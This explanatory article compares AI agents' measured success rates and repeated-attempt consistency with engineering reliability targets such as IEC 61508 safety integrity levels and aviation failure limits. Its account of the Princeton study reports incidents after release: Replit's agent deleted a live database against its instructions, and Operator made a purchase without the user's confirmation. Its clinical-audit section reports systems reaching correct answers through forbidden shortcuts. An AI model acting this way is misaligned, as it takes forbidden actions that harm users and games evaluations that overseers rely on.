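# The gap between AI agents' measured success rates and engineering reliability targets

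## How agent success rates and engineering reliability targets are expressed

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching, editing files, changing database records or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. Researchers usually measure agents by the share of realistic test tasks they complete, and published figures often fall between 50% and 95%. Engineers who design aircraft controls or the protective systems of chemical plants instead set a limit on how often a system may fail. The strictest limits allow only one failure in a billion hours.

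The gap between agents' measured success rates and engineering reliability targets often comes up in arguments about whether agents should be allowed to act without a person checking their work first. Some people think the gap rules this out, others expect rapid progress to close it, and others think the two figures measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly. Judging these views requires knowing how each figure is produced.

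### Success rates and repeated attempts

An attempt, or run, is one try at one task from a fresh start. The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean success rate as the dominant way of evaluating agents. This rate is often based on a single attempt per task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives two well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) as examples: SWE-bench, where agents resolve reported problems in real software projects, and WebArena, where they carry out multi-step tasks on websites.

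Two further measures apply when an agent tries the same task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so pass@3, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 99.2%. But pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%.

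The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can pick out the successful attempt. Pass@k suits work such as writing code, where automatic tests can find the one program that runs among several that don't. In customer service, each customer has one conversation, and a wrong refund goes out before anyone can compare it with a better attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated retail and airline customers, introduced pass^k for this reason. It keeps the customer's instructions and the database the same across repeated attempts, so the attempts vary only because of randomness in how the language models word their messages. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

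Benchmarks average both measures over many tasks, and the average success rate does not determine either of them. A steady agent that always completes half of a benchmark's tasks and never completes the other half has a success rate of 50%, as does an erratic agent that has an even chance on every task. The steady agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%, while the erratic agent's are 87.5% and 12.5%. The steady agent is much better for someone who wants to hand over work, since a few trials show which tasks not to give it.

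Rabanser and colleagues use a score called outcome consistency to measure how far repeated attempts at a task agree with each other. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, and then average over the tasks. An agent that gets the same result on every attempt at a given task scores 1, and an agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0. Even an agent that always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

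All these definitions use an agent's true probability of success on a task, which testers can only estimate. They run n attempts, count c successes, and work out the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight successes in ten attempts there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only successes, which gives a pass^3 of 47%. At larger k the estimate becomes fragile. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulated conversations, uses the same eight successes in ten to arrive at a pass^8 of 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten attempts cannot support that reading. An agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The formula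 gives zero for seven successes in ten, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten; those values average out to the correct 17% over many tasks at that true rate, but on one task the result is mostly luck.

### Nines

Percentages are awkward for comparing very reliable systems, because everything of interest happens in the last few decimals. Engineers count nines instead: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three. The general formula is

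nines = −log₁₀(failure probability)

and it also covers values in between. A success rate of 50% is 0.3 nines, 80% is 0.7, 95% is 1.3, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3.

Each additional nine divides the number of failures by ten, and each halving of failures adds about 0.3 nines, whatever the starting rate. An agent that improves from 50% to 95% success gains 45 percentage points and one nine. Improving from 95% to 99.9% adds less than five points but 1.7 nines, because failures fall fiftyfold. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would fail 500 times a day at 50%, 50 times at 95% and once at 99.9%.

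### The three units of engineering targets

A number of nines has no meaning until someone states what it counts. Engineers use three units.

Failure per demand is the probability that a system fails when it is called on once. It suits equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong, such as a chemical plant's emergency shut-down system. Failure per hour is the expected number of failures in an hour of operation. It suits equipment that runs continuously or often, such as a car's engine management system. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the boundary at one demand a year. Engineers state a probability per demand up to that frequency and a rate per hour above it.

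The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover in its introductory guide to the subject, IEC (2004). When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a circuit must cut the motor and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. Each lift of the cover is a demand, and a dangerous failure is one in which the blade keeps turning. A fault that stops the blade for no reason is a nuisance and does not count as a dangerous failure.

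Engineers can convert between the two units if they know how often demands arise. Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* that the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate together determine the required probability of failure on demand. If pressure in a vessel runs too high once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate one unprotected event in 2,000 years, the protective system may fail on at most one demand in 200.

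Availability, the third unit, is the share of time a service is up. Five nines of availability, or 99.999%, allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. Availability covers only whether the service responds, so a booking system that was up all year but got every booking wrong would have perfect availability.

The table lists the best-known targets. The first four rows are the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades a protective function from level 1, the least demanding, to level 4.

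| Target | Dangerous failures per demand (low-demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous mode) | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (1% to 10%) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | – |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | – |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | – |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – |
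| US aviation guidance, catastrophic failure conditions | – | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, per flight hour | – |
| Five-nines availability | – | – | 10⁻⁵ (about five minutes a year) |

The hourly figures for the four levels are four orders of magnitude lower than the figures per demand, mostly because the units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴, so the two sets of bands describe roughly the same number of accidents at one demand a year, the frequency at which engineers switch from one column to the other.

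In low-demand mode, a system enters level 4 when its probability of dangerous failure falls below 10⁻⁴. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw on these standards for their own measures of agents, describe level 4 as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times stricter. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets 10⁻⁵ per demand as the bottom of the level 4 band and the lowest figure that anyone may claim for a single electronic safety system in low-demand mode. The lowest in the other mode is 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC chose these limits as the best that relatively complex systems, including programmable ones, could achieve at the time, and it allowed that simpler designs might do better.

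Even 10⁻⁴ is rarely required of a single protective function. The version of the standard for process plants such as refineries (IEC, 2003) uses the same bands. In it, IEC calls for plants to avoid level 4 functions where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of the equipment. It recommends that designers consider making the process itself safer or adding more layers of protection, so that no single function has to be so reliable.

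At the low end of the scale, a level 1 function may fail on between 1% and 10% of demands, which is between one and two nines. Below level 1, IEC lets a process plant count an ordinary control system as a layer of protection, but only on the assumption that it cuts risk by less than a factor of ten. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and it accepts one in a hundred only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Some engineering scales therefore start below three nines. An agent that fails on 5% of its tasks would fall within the level 1 band, although that band covers only the dangerous failures of one narrow function with other protections around it.

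Aviation has some of the strictest reliability targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions by severity and limits the average probability per flight hour for each class. The limit is about 10⁻³ for minor conditions, which slightly raise the crew's workload or cause some discomfort, and about 10⁻⁵ for major ones. It is about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, which cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. Failures with no effect on safety have no limit.

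The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. In practice, this means that any one of these failures should never happen to a given type of aeroplane. A type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure at the permitted rate would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

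The circular also does not have the force of law, and the FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times higher than the target as being "on the order of" it. The FAA treats meeting the target as some evidence of compliance, which may not be enough, and separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

### The apparent size of the gap

An agent with a 95% success rate has 1.3 nines. To reach 99.9%, the boundary between levels 2 and 3 for failures per demand, it would have to fail 50 times less often, a gap of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The aviation target is 7.7 orders of magnitude away, a factor of 50 million.

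These subtractions are unsound because a success rate counts failures of every kind per task, while the aviation target counts one catastrophic kind per flight hour. Changing the unit alone can move the result by more than an order of magnitude. An agent that attempts 20 tasks an hour and fails 5% of them averages one failure an hour, which is 9 orders of magnitude from one in a billion. Measured per task, the gap is 7.7 orders of magnitude.

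## What agents score on one attempt and on repeated attempts

*τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k in 2024, also showed how far pass^k can fall below the ordinary success rate. *Beyond pass@1* reports that on the benchmark's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed only 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but it must be pass^8, because pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which cannot be lower than the chance of success in one.) GPT-4o is an old model, and these figures now matter mainly for what they show about the pattern of its failures.

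If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, it would succeed on all eight attempts 0.61⁸ of the time, or 1.9%. The reported pass^8 is about 13 times higher because some tasks are easier than others. An agent with a 95% success rate on a task will succeed on all eight attempts 66% of the time, while one with a 30% rate almost never will. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks therefore has a higher pass^8 than one where every task is equally hard, even if the average success rate is the same.

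For example, GPT-4o would average 61% and have a pass^8 of 25% if it always completed a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each attempt at the others. Other mixtures also fit these two numbers, but in all of them failures cluster on certain tasks. If GPT-4o always completed some tasks and never completed the rest, its pass^8 would equal its average of 61%.

An agent with a 61% success rate fails 39 of every 100 tasks, whether or not its failures cluster on particular tasks. Its pass^8 of 25% is the chance that eight customers who all make the same request all get what they need. If the eight customers bring different tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark, all of them will succeed about 1.9% of the time, however much the failures cluster.

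### Results in other fields

Researchers have since repeated attempts in other fields. In coding, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They did this with each combination of two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings, for 60,000 attempts in total.

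*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergencies. The model acts as the pilot who monitors the instruments and sets the switches while another pilot flies. The 73 tasks come from 12 emergency scenarios, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire, in the handbooks of two light aircraft. An attempt succeeds only if the model reaches every goal the handbook requires and breaks no safety rules. Each model tried each task three times.

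*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on auditing hospital records, using 750 cases built on questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold on 107 problems in operations research, the mathematical planning of things like freight routes and staff rotas. The agent writes and runs a program that produces a plan, and a hidden checker tests whether the plan obeys every rule and is good enough.

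The table gives success rates with the equivalent number of nines in brackets. The last two rows have single-attempt rates only.

| Benchmark | Task | Model and year of result | One attempt (nines) | All k attempts (nines) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | Customer service | GPT-4o, 2024 | 61% (0.4) | 25%, k = 8 (0.1) | *Beyond pass@1* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | Devstral-2, 2026 | 63.5% (0.4) | 49.1%, k = 5 (0.3) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
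| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | DeepSWE-preview, 2026 | 34.4% (0.2) | 15.5%, k = 5 (0.1) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| AeroCopilotBench | Aircraft emergencies | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 72.6% (0.6) | 53.4%, k = 3 (0.3) | Yuan and colleagues |
| AeroCopilotBench | Aircraft emergencies | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026 | 59.4% (0.4) | 42.5%, k = 3 (0.2) | Yuan and colleagues |
| AeroCopilotBench | Aircraft emergencies | Qwen3.7-Max, 2026 | 58.9% (0.4) | 50.7%, k = 3 (0.3) | Yuan and colleagues |
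| CliniCARE-Bench | Clinical record audit | Best of 16 systems, 2026 | 76.1% (0.6) | – | Chatrath and colleagues |
| ORAgentBench | Operations research | Best of 14 combinations, 2026 | 35.5% (0.2) | – | Li and colleagues |

None of these results reaches one nine. The rows are hard to compare because the tasks differ and because eight successes in a row is a stricter test than three.

The rates also depend on how hard the researchers made their tests. Chatrath and colleagues balanced clear cases with ones the records cannot settle, so their 76.1% does not estimate accuracy on everyday work. Li and colleagues adjusted their data so that no problem would be trivial, and the best agent passed only 20.6% of the tasks they graded as hard.

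Single-attempt rates can also be too high. Chatrath and colleagues listed forbidden shortcuts for each question and checked whether systems that answered correctly had used any. When they stopped counting those answers as correct, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system, and the ranking changed. In the worst-affected system, about one correct answer in five involved a forbidden shortcut. An agent that uses a shortcut to get the right answer may fail on a slightly different case.

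### How much depends on luck

Repeated attempts show how many tasks an agent completes only some of the time. Devstral-2, an openly available coding model, completed 49.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on all five attempts, failed 23.8% on all five, and had mixed results on the remaining 27.1%. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model, had mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for each model, Devstral-2 would have had mixed results on 89% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview on 87%. Most tasks in the benchmark are therefore predictable for a given agent, although an agent would also always fail a task with a faulty answer key.

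Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two attempts at the same task often begin to differ within the first few per cent of their text. Each step builds on what came before, so these small differences grow into different approaches to the problem.

Results still varied from run to run when the language model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. At zero, a model should always choose the most probable next piece of text, but rounding errors and the way servers process many requests at once affect the calculation. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, a temperature of zero also lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2 scored about the same either way.

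In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs, the same agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. A new model that scores two or three points higher on a single run may therefore be no better than the old one.

### Two models with the same average

In the aircraft tests, Yuan and colleagues found that 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%) had at least one success and one failure in three attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for each model, about 61% of the pairs would have had such mixed results. Pass^3 ranged from 0.027 to 0.534 across the 12 models.

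Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made 219 attempts, three at each of 73 tasks, and had almost the same success rate. Qwen succeeded 129 times (0.589) and Gemini 130 times (0.594). But Qwen succeeded on all three attempts at 37 tasks and Gemini at only 31, so their pass^3 was 0.507 and 0.425.

Qwen completed 37 tasks on all three attempts, for 111 successes, and had 18 more successes spread over the remaining 36 tasks. Gemini completed only 31 tasks on all three attempts, for 93 successes, and had 37 more spread over the remaining 42. A task with a mixed result has one or two successes, so Qwen had between 9 and 18 mixed tasks and Gemini had between 19 and 37.

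Pass^3 can rank models in the opposite order from the success rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on more attempts than MiniMax-M2.5 (29.2% versus 22.4%) but had a lower pass^3 (8.2% versus 11.0%).

To find out why the models failed, Yuan and colleagues examined all 557 failed attempts by four of them. The most common label was inconsistent execution, which applied to 54.4% of the failures. In most of these cases, the model left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, with no explanation in its written reasoning. These failures look like slips that a second attempt might well avoid.

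In 39.1% of the failures, the model gave a reason for doing something that the aircraft's handbook rules out. For example, one model left the standby battery off when restoring electrical power after a fire, because it had turned the battery off during the fire procedure. That reason is sensible in general but wrong for that aircraft. The same model may repeat such a mistake on a second attempt, and a different model may make it too. Cases where at least three of the four models gave the same type of reason came mostly from four of the 12 scenarios.

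The two stronger models missed fewer requirements without giving a reason than the two weaker ones did (109 and 114, compared with 526 and 241). All four missed a similar number with a reason, between 117 and 164. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest score of the 12 models and was not one of the four whose failures the researchers examined, also did worse in the four scenarios than in a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally hard. It succeeded on 40% of attempts in the four scenarios and 80% in the comparison set.

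The models took these tests without the handbook and checklist that real pilots have. A checklist might prevent many slips and reasoned mistakes, but the experiment did not try this.

### The repeated runs of METR

The largest set of repeated attempts comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR has run dozens of AI models several times each on software tasks that take a person from a few seconds to many hours, and has published the result of each run.

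METR's standard method treats all runs as independent once the length of the task is known. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and calls this assumption "certainly wrong", but adds that the method's success rates for each task length may still be right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares sets of runs by the same model on the same task. In 83% of these sets, all the runs succeeded or all of them failed, while about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

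Nguyen and Fithian built a better statistical model that accounts for this agreement between runs. It gives each task a hidden difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes a person, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and factors specific to the task. Another term, ρ, captures any agreement between an AI model's runs that difficulty doesn't explain, such as when the model is unusually good at one task. If ρ is zero, the runs are independent once the difficulty is known. As ρ approaches one, an AI model's runs on the same task almost always agree.

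Runs on the same task tend to agree, so requiring repeated success lowers scores less than it would if the runs were independent. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao also reports, calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, it was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon in METR's older set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter in the newer set. An agent with a one-hour time horizon on a single attempt would have a horizon of about 26 minutes if it had to succeed four times in a row.

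The drop would be larger if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. For four independent runs to succeed half the time, each run has to succeed 84% of the time, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. METR's curve for the success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. When β is 1, the success rate reaches 84% at 0.19h, which makes the time horizon 5.3 times shorter. Zhao estimates a β of 1 or less for most of the models, and a lower β would make the drop larger still. If each task either always or never succeeded, the time horizon would not shrink at all. The measured factor of about 2.3 lies between these extremes, as GPT-4o's 25% does on τ-bench.

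Server faults might also explain the agreement between runs, because runs that METR launched at the same time shared servers and could have failed together. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no sign that runs in the same batch agreed more often. However, this test would usually miss a small effect, and it cannot detect a problem that affected every batch. Zhao also warns that the older and newer sets of tasks have 155 tasks in common, so the similar factors of 2.33 and 2.39 are not two separate confirmations.

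### What a low pass^k means for someone using an agent

A low pass^k can mean that an agent fails many tasks every time or that its results vary between attempts. Comparing pass^k with the success rate helps to tell these apart. Qwen's pass^3 was 8 percentage points below its success rate, and Gemini's was 17 points below. Researchers at Princeton found a substantial difference between pass@k and pass^k in every model they tested.

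The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, argues that a consistent agent's failures are easier to debug, which is true if someone can work out what the failed tasks have in common. But if the work is easy to check, an erratic agent may succeed on a second attempt at a task that a consistent agent would fail again.

Repeated attempts can also be used to select tasks that an agent completes more reliably. Dividing pass^4 by pass^3 gives the success rate on the fourth attempt for tasks that succeeded on the first three. If attempts at the same task are independent, this rate rises with each success because hard tasks drop out, so the average rate over the earlier steps is a lower limit for the next one. Qwen's pass^k fell from 58.9% for one attempt to 50.7% for three, or about 7% per added attempt, so tasks it completed three times in a row should succeed on the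 fourth attempt at least 93% of the time. The limit is 85% for Gemini and, after five successes in a row, 94% for Devstral-2.

Qwen goes from 0.4 nines to at least 1.1 by giving up about half of the tasks. The limits are rough because there are only 73 tasks and many are variations on the same scenario.

Most real work is not one task repeated, so anyone using an agent also has to predict how it will do on tasks it has not tried. Being able to identify in advance the tasks an agent is likely to fail matters as much here as its average success rate. The type of task sometimes helps identify them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 27% of its attempts overall, and the four difficult scenarios contained 60% of those failures but only 27% of the tasks. Excluding those scenarios would raise its success rate from 73% to 85%, or from 0.6 nines to 0.8.

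Task length is a less dependable guide. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models, but there was almost no difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. *Beyond pass@1* describes a test of ten openly available models on 396 tasks, scored with partial credit. In software engineering, the score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

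It would help most if agents could tell which tasks they were going to fail. According to Princeton, recent models' reported confidence matches their average accuracy better than it used to, but their ability to tell which tasks they will complete has stagnated. The clinical audits had a similar result. Chatrath and colleagues allowed systems to answer that the records were incomplete or the case was medically ambiguous. All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have declined than to decline when there was a definite answer, so a hospital that relied on them to refer doubtful cases would receive too few.

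## The view that agents are too unreliable to work unsupervised

Because of results like these, some researchers think agents should not yet do important work without a person checking it. In *New Paper*, an essay about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. They do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

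The three Princeton computer scientists distinguish an agent's accuracy, meaning how often it succeeds, from its reliability, meaning how it fails. Reliability covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes, can tell when it is probably wrong and avoids serious damage. Users can work around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but the main protection against random failures is to make them very rare. The researchers estimate that agents must succeed three to five nines of the time (99.9% to 99.999%) before the way they fail stops mattering.

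They give no calculation for the estimate, and the failure rates at its two ends differ by a factor of 100. The agent with the highest success rate in their study averaged 80% over two benchmarks, so it would have to fail 200 times less often to reach the lower end, 99.9%, and 20,000 times less often to reach the upper end, 99.999%. They suggest that unreliability may be one reason agents have affected the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores have risen quickly.

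Rabanser and colleagues also point to failures after release. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Other examples involve chatbots that only answered questions. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

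These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody has counted the attempts that went well. For three of the incidents, Rabanser and colleagues name the measures that could have given a warning before release. They matched the measures to the incidents in hindsight and did not test any of the three systems.

### Equal work for every nine

Whether agents are on track depends on how hard it is to add each further nine of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, makes the same claim from experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Karpathy called it "a march of nines",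 in which each nine takes the same amount of work and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first.

Karpathy recalled a faultless ride in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014, which made him think a product was close. He thinks his team at Tesla then got through two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.9% would take three to five years, and going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten.

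This is a rough guide at best, since it comes from one team working on one task, and Karpathy did not say whether he was counting trips, miles or hours. He also based his forecast that agents will take about a decade to mature on his general sense of the field after some 15 years in it, and on abilities that agents lack, such as remembering what someone has told them.

Karpathy's explanation is that many situations come up in a product that never came up in a demonstration, and engineers have to deal with each one. If they need to see 100 failures to understand what is going wrong, they must run about 1,000 attempts at a 90% success rate, 10,000 at 99% and 100,000 at 99.9%. Each nine would then take ten times as much testing as the last, so it would be optimistic to assume that each takes equal work unless each test also takes less work. But a better general model may remove many kinds of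 failure without anyone having to find them one by one. Neither Karpathy nor the Princeton researchers offer measurements that would decide between these possibilities.

If each nine takes the same amount of work and developers put in more work every year, each nine will arrive sooner than the one before. Karpathy's claim makes a sudden jump from 95% to 99.999% unlikely, but it is compatible with fast progress.

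Patel questioned the comparison with cars because self-driving teams had to build basic perception and common sense, while language models already have some general understanding. He suggested that moving agents into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone must fill. He accepted that software is far easier to change than physical machines and that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car.

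Karpathy thinks the need for many nines of reliability extends to software that companies rely on, where one mistake can expose the personal details of millions of people. He does not apply it to casual projects. Patel added that a person makes a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent with the same error rate for the same amount of work would make its first mistake much sooner because it works much faster. An agent can therefore match a person's failure rate per task and still cause more failures in a month.

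### How the Princeton researchers tested reliability

The main evidence for this view is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. The second is the airline section of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

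Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions and then changed one thing at a time. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated how people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. One rewritten question was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

In another test, the researchers changed the format of the data, for instance by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. In a third, they made 20% of the agent's tool calls fail at first, with time-outs, server errors and similar faults. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to list any rule violations in the record of each attempt, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount.

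From these tests they calculated twelve measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1, in four groups:

- Consistency compares repeated attempts at the same task. Besides outcome consistency, it covers whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time, whether it uses them in the same order, and how much its costs vary.
- Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1.
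- Predictability concerns the agent's confidence. Calibration measures how closely its stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two: it is one minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.
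- Safety covers the share of attempts in which the agent broke no rules (compliance) and how serious the violations were in the others (harm).

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, has the results for all 15 agents. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, with GPT-5.5, one of the newest. Each figure is an average over the two benchmarks, and higher is better.

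| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69–0.87 |
| Consistency: outcome | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency: kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency: order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency: costs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.81 |
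| Robustness: tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness: data formats | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness: rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability: calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability: discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety: compliance | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety: harm | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39–0.88 |

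The researchers conclude that two years of large gains in success rates brought only small gains in reliability. They found the same pattern after adding GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models for the final version. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

GPT-5.5's reliability also varies with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, with consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues think a booking system may make consistent behaviour easier because it allows only a limited set of actions, while the open web offers many more ways to go wrong. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

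Agents coped well with failing tools but less well with reworded requests. In the worst case, rewording reduced one agent's successes by 24%. The test of failing tools was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests, because in the published pseudocode the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so agents have to deal with an error on about 2% of calls.

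On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings did not distinguish the tasks they had completed from the ones they had failed. Only the ratings of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did so to some extent. With most of the models, a company could not have relied on these ratings to decide when to let the agent act alone and when to send a case to a person.

### The correction to outcome consistency

A task with four successes in five runs has a success rate p of 0.8, so its outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04. One success in five also gives 0.36, because the formula treats successes and failures alike.

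The preprint used a faulty formula. Princeton explains that it divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at the same success rate, but calculated the variance with a correction meant for estimating a whole population from a small sample, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to zero. Four successes in five scored the same as three, and the measure amounted to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

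Four readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula divides the observed variance, p(1 − p), by 0.25, the largest possible variance for success-or-failure results, and subtracts that ratio from one, which gives (2p − 1)². Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint, including those in the researchers' own essay, are therefore out of date.

The corrected score still tends to overestimate the agent's underlying consistency, because a few attempts can agree by luck. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

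### Why reliability can stay flat while failures become rarer

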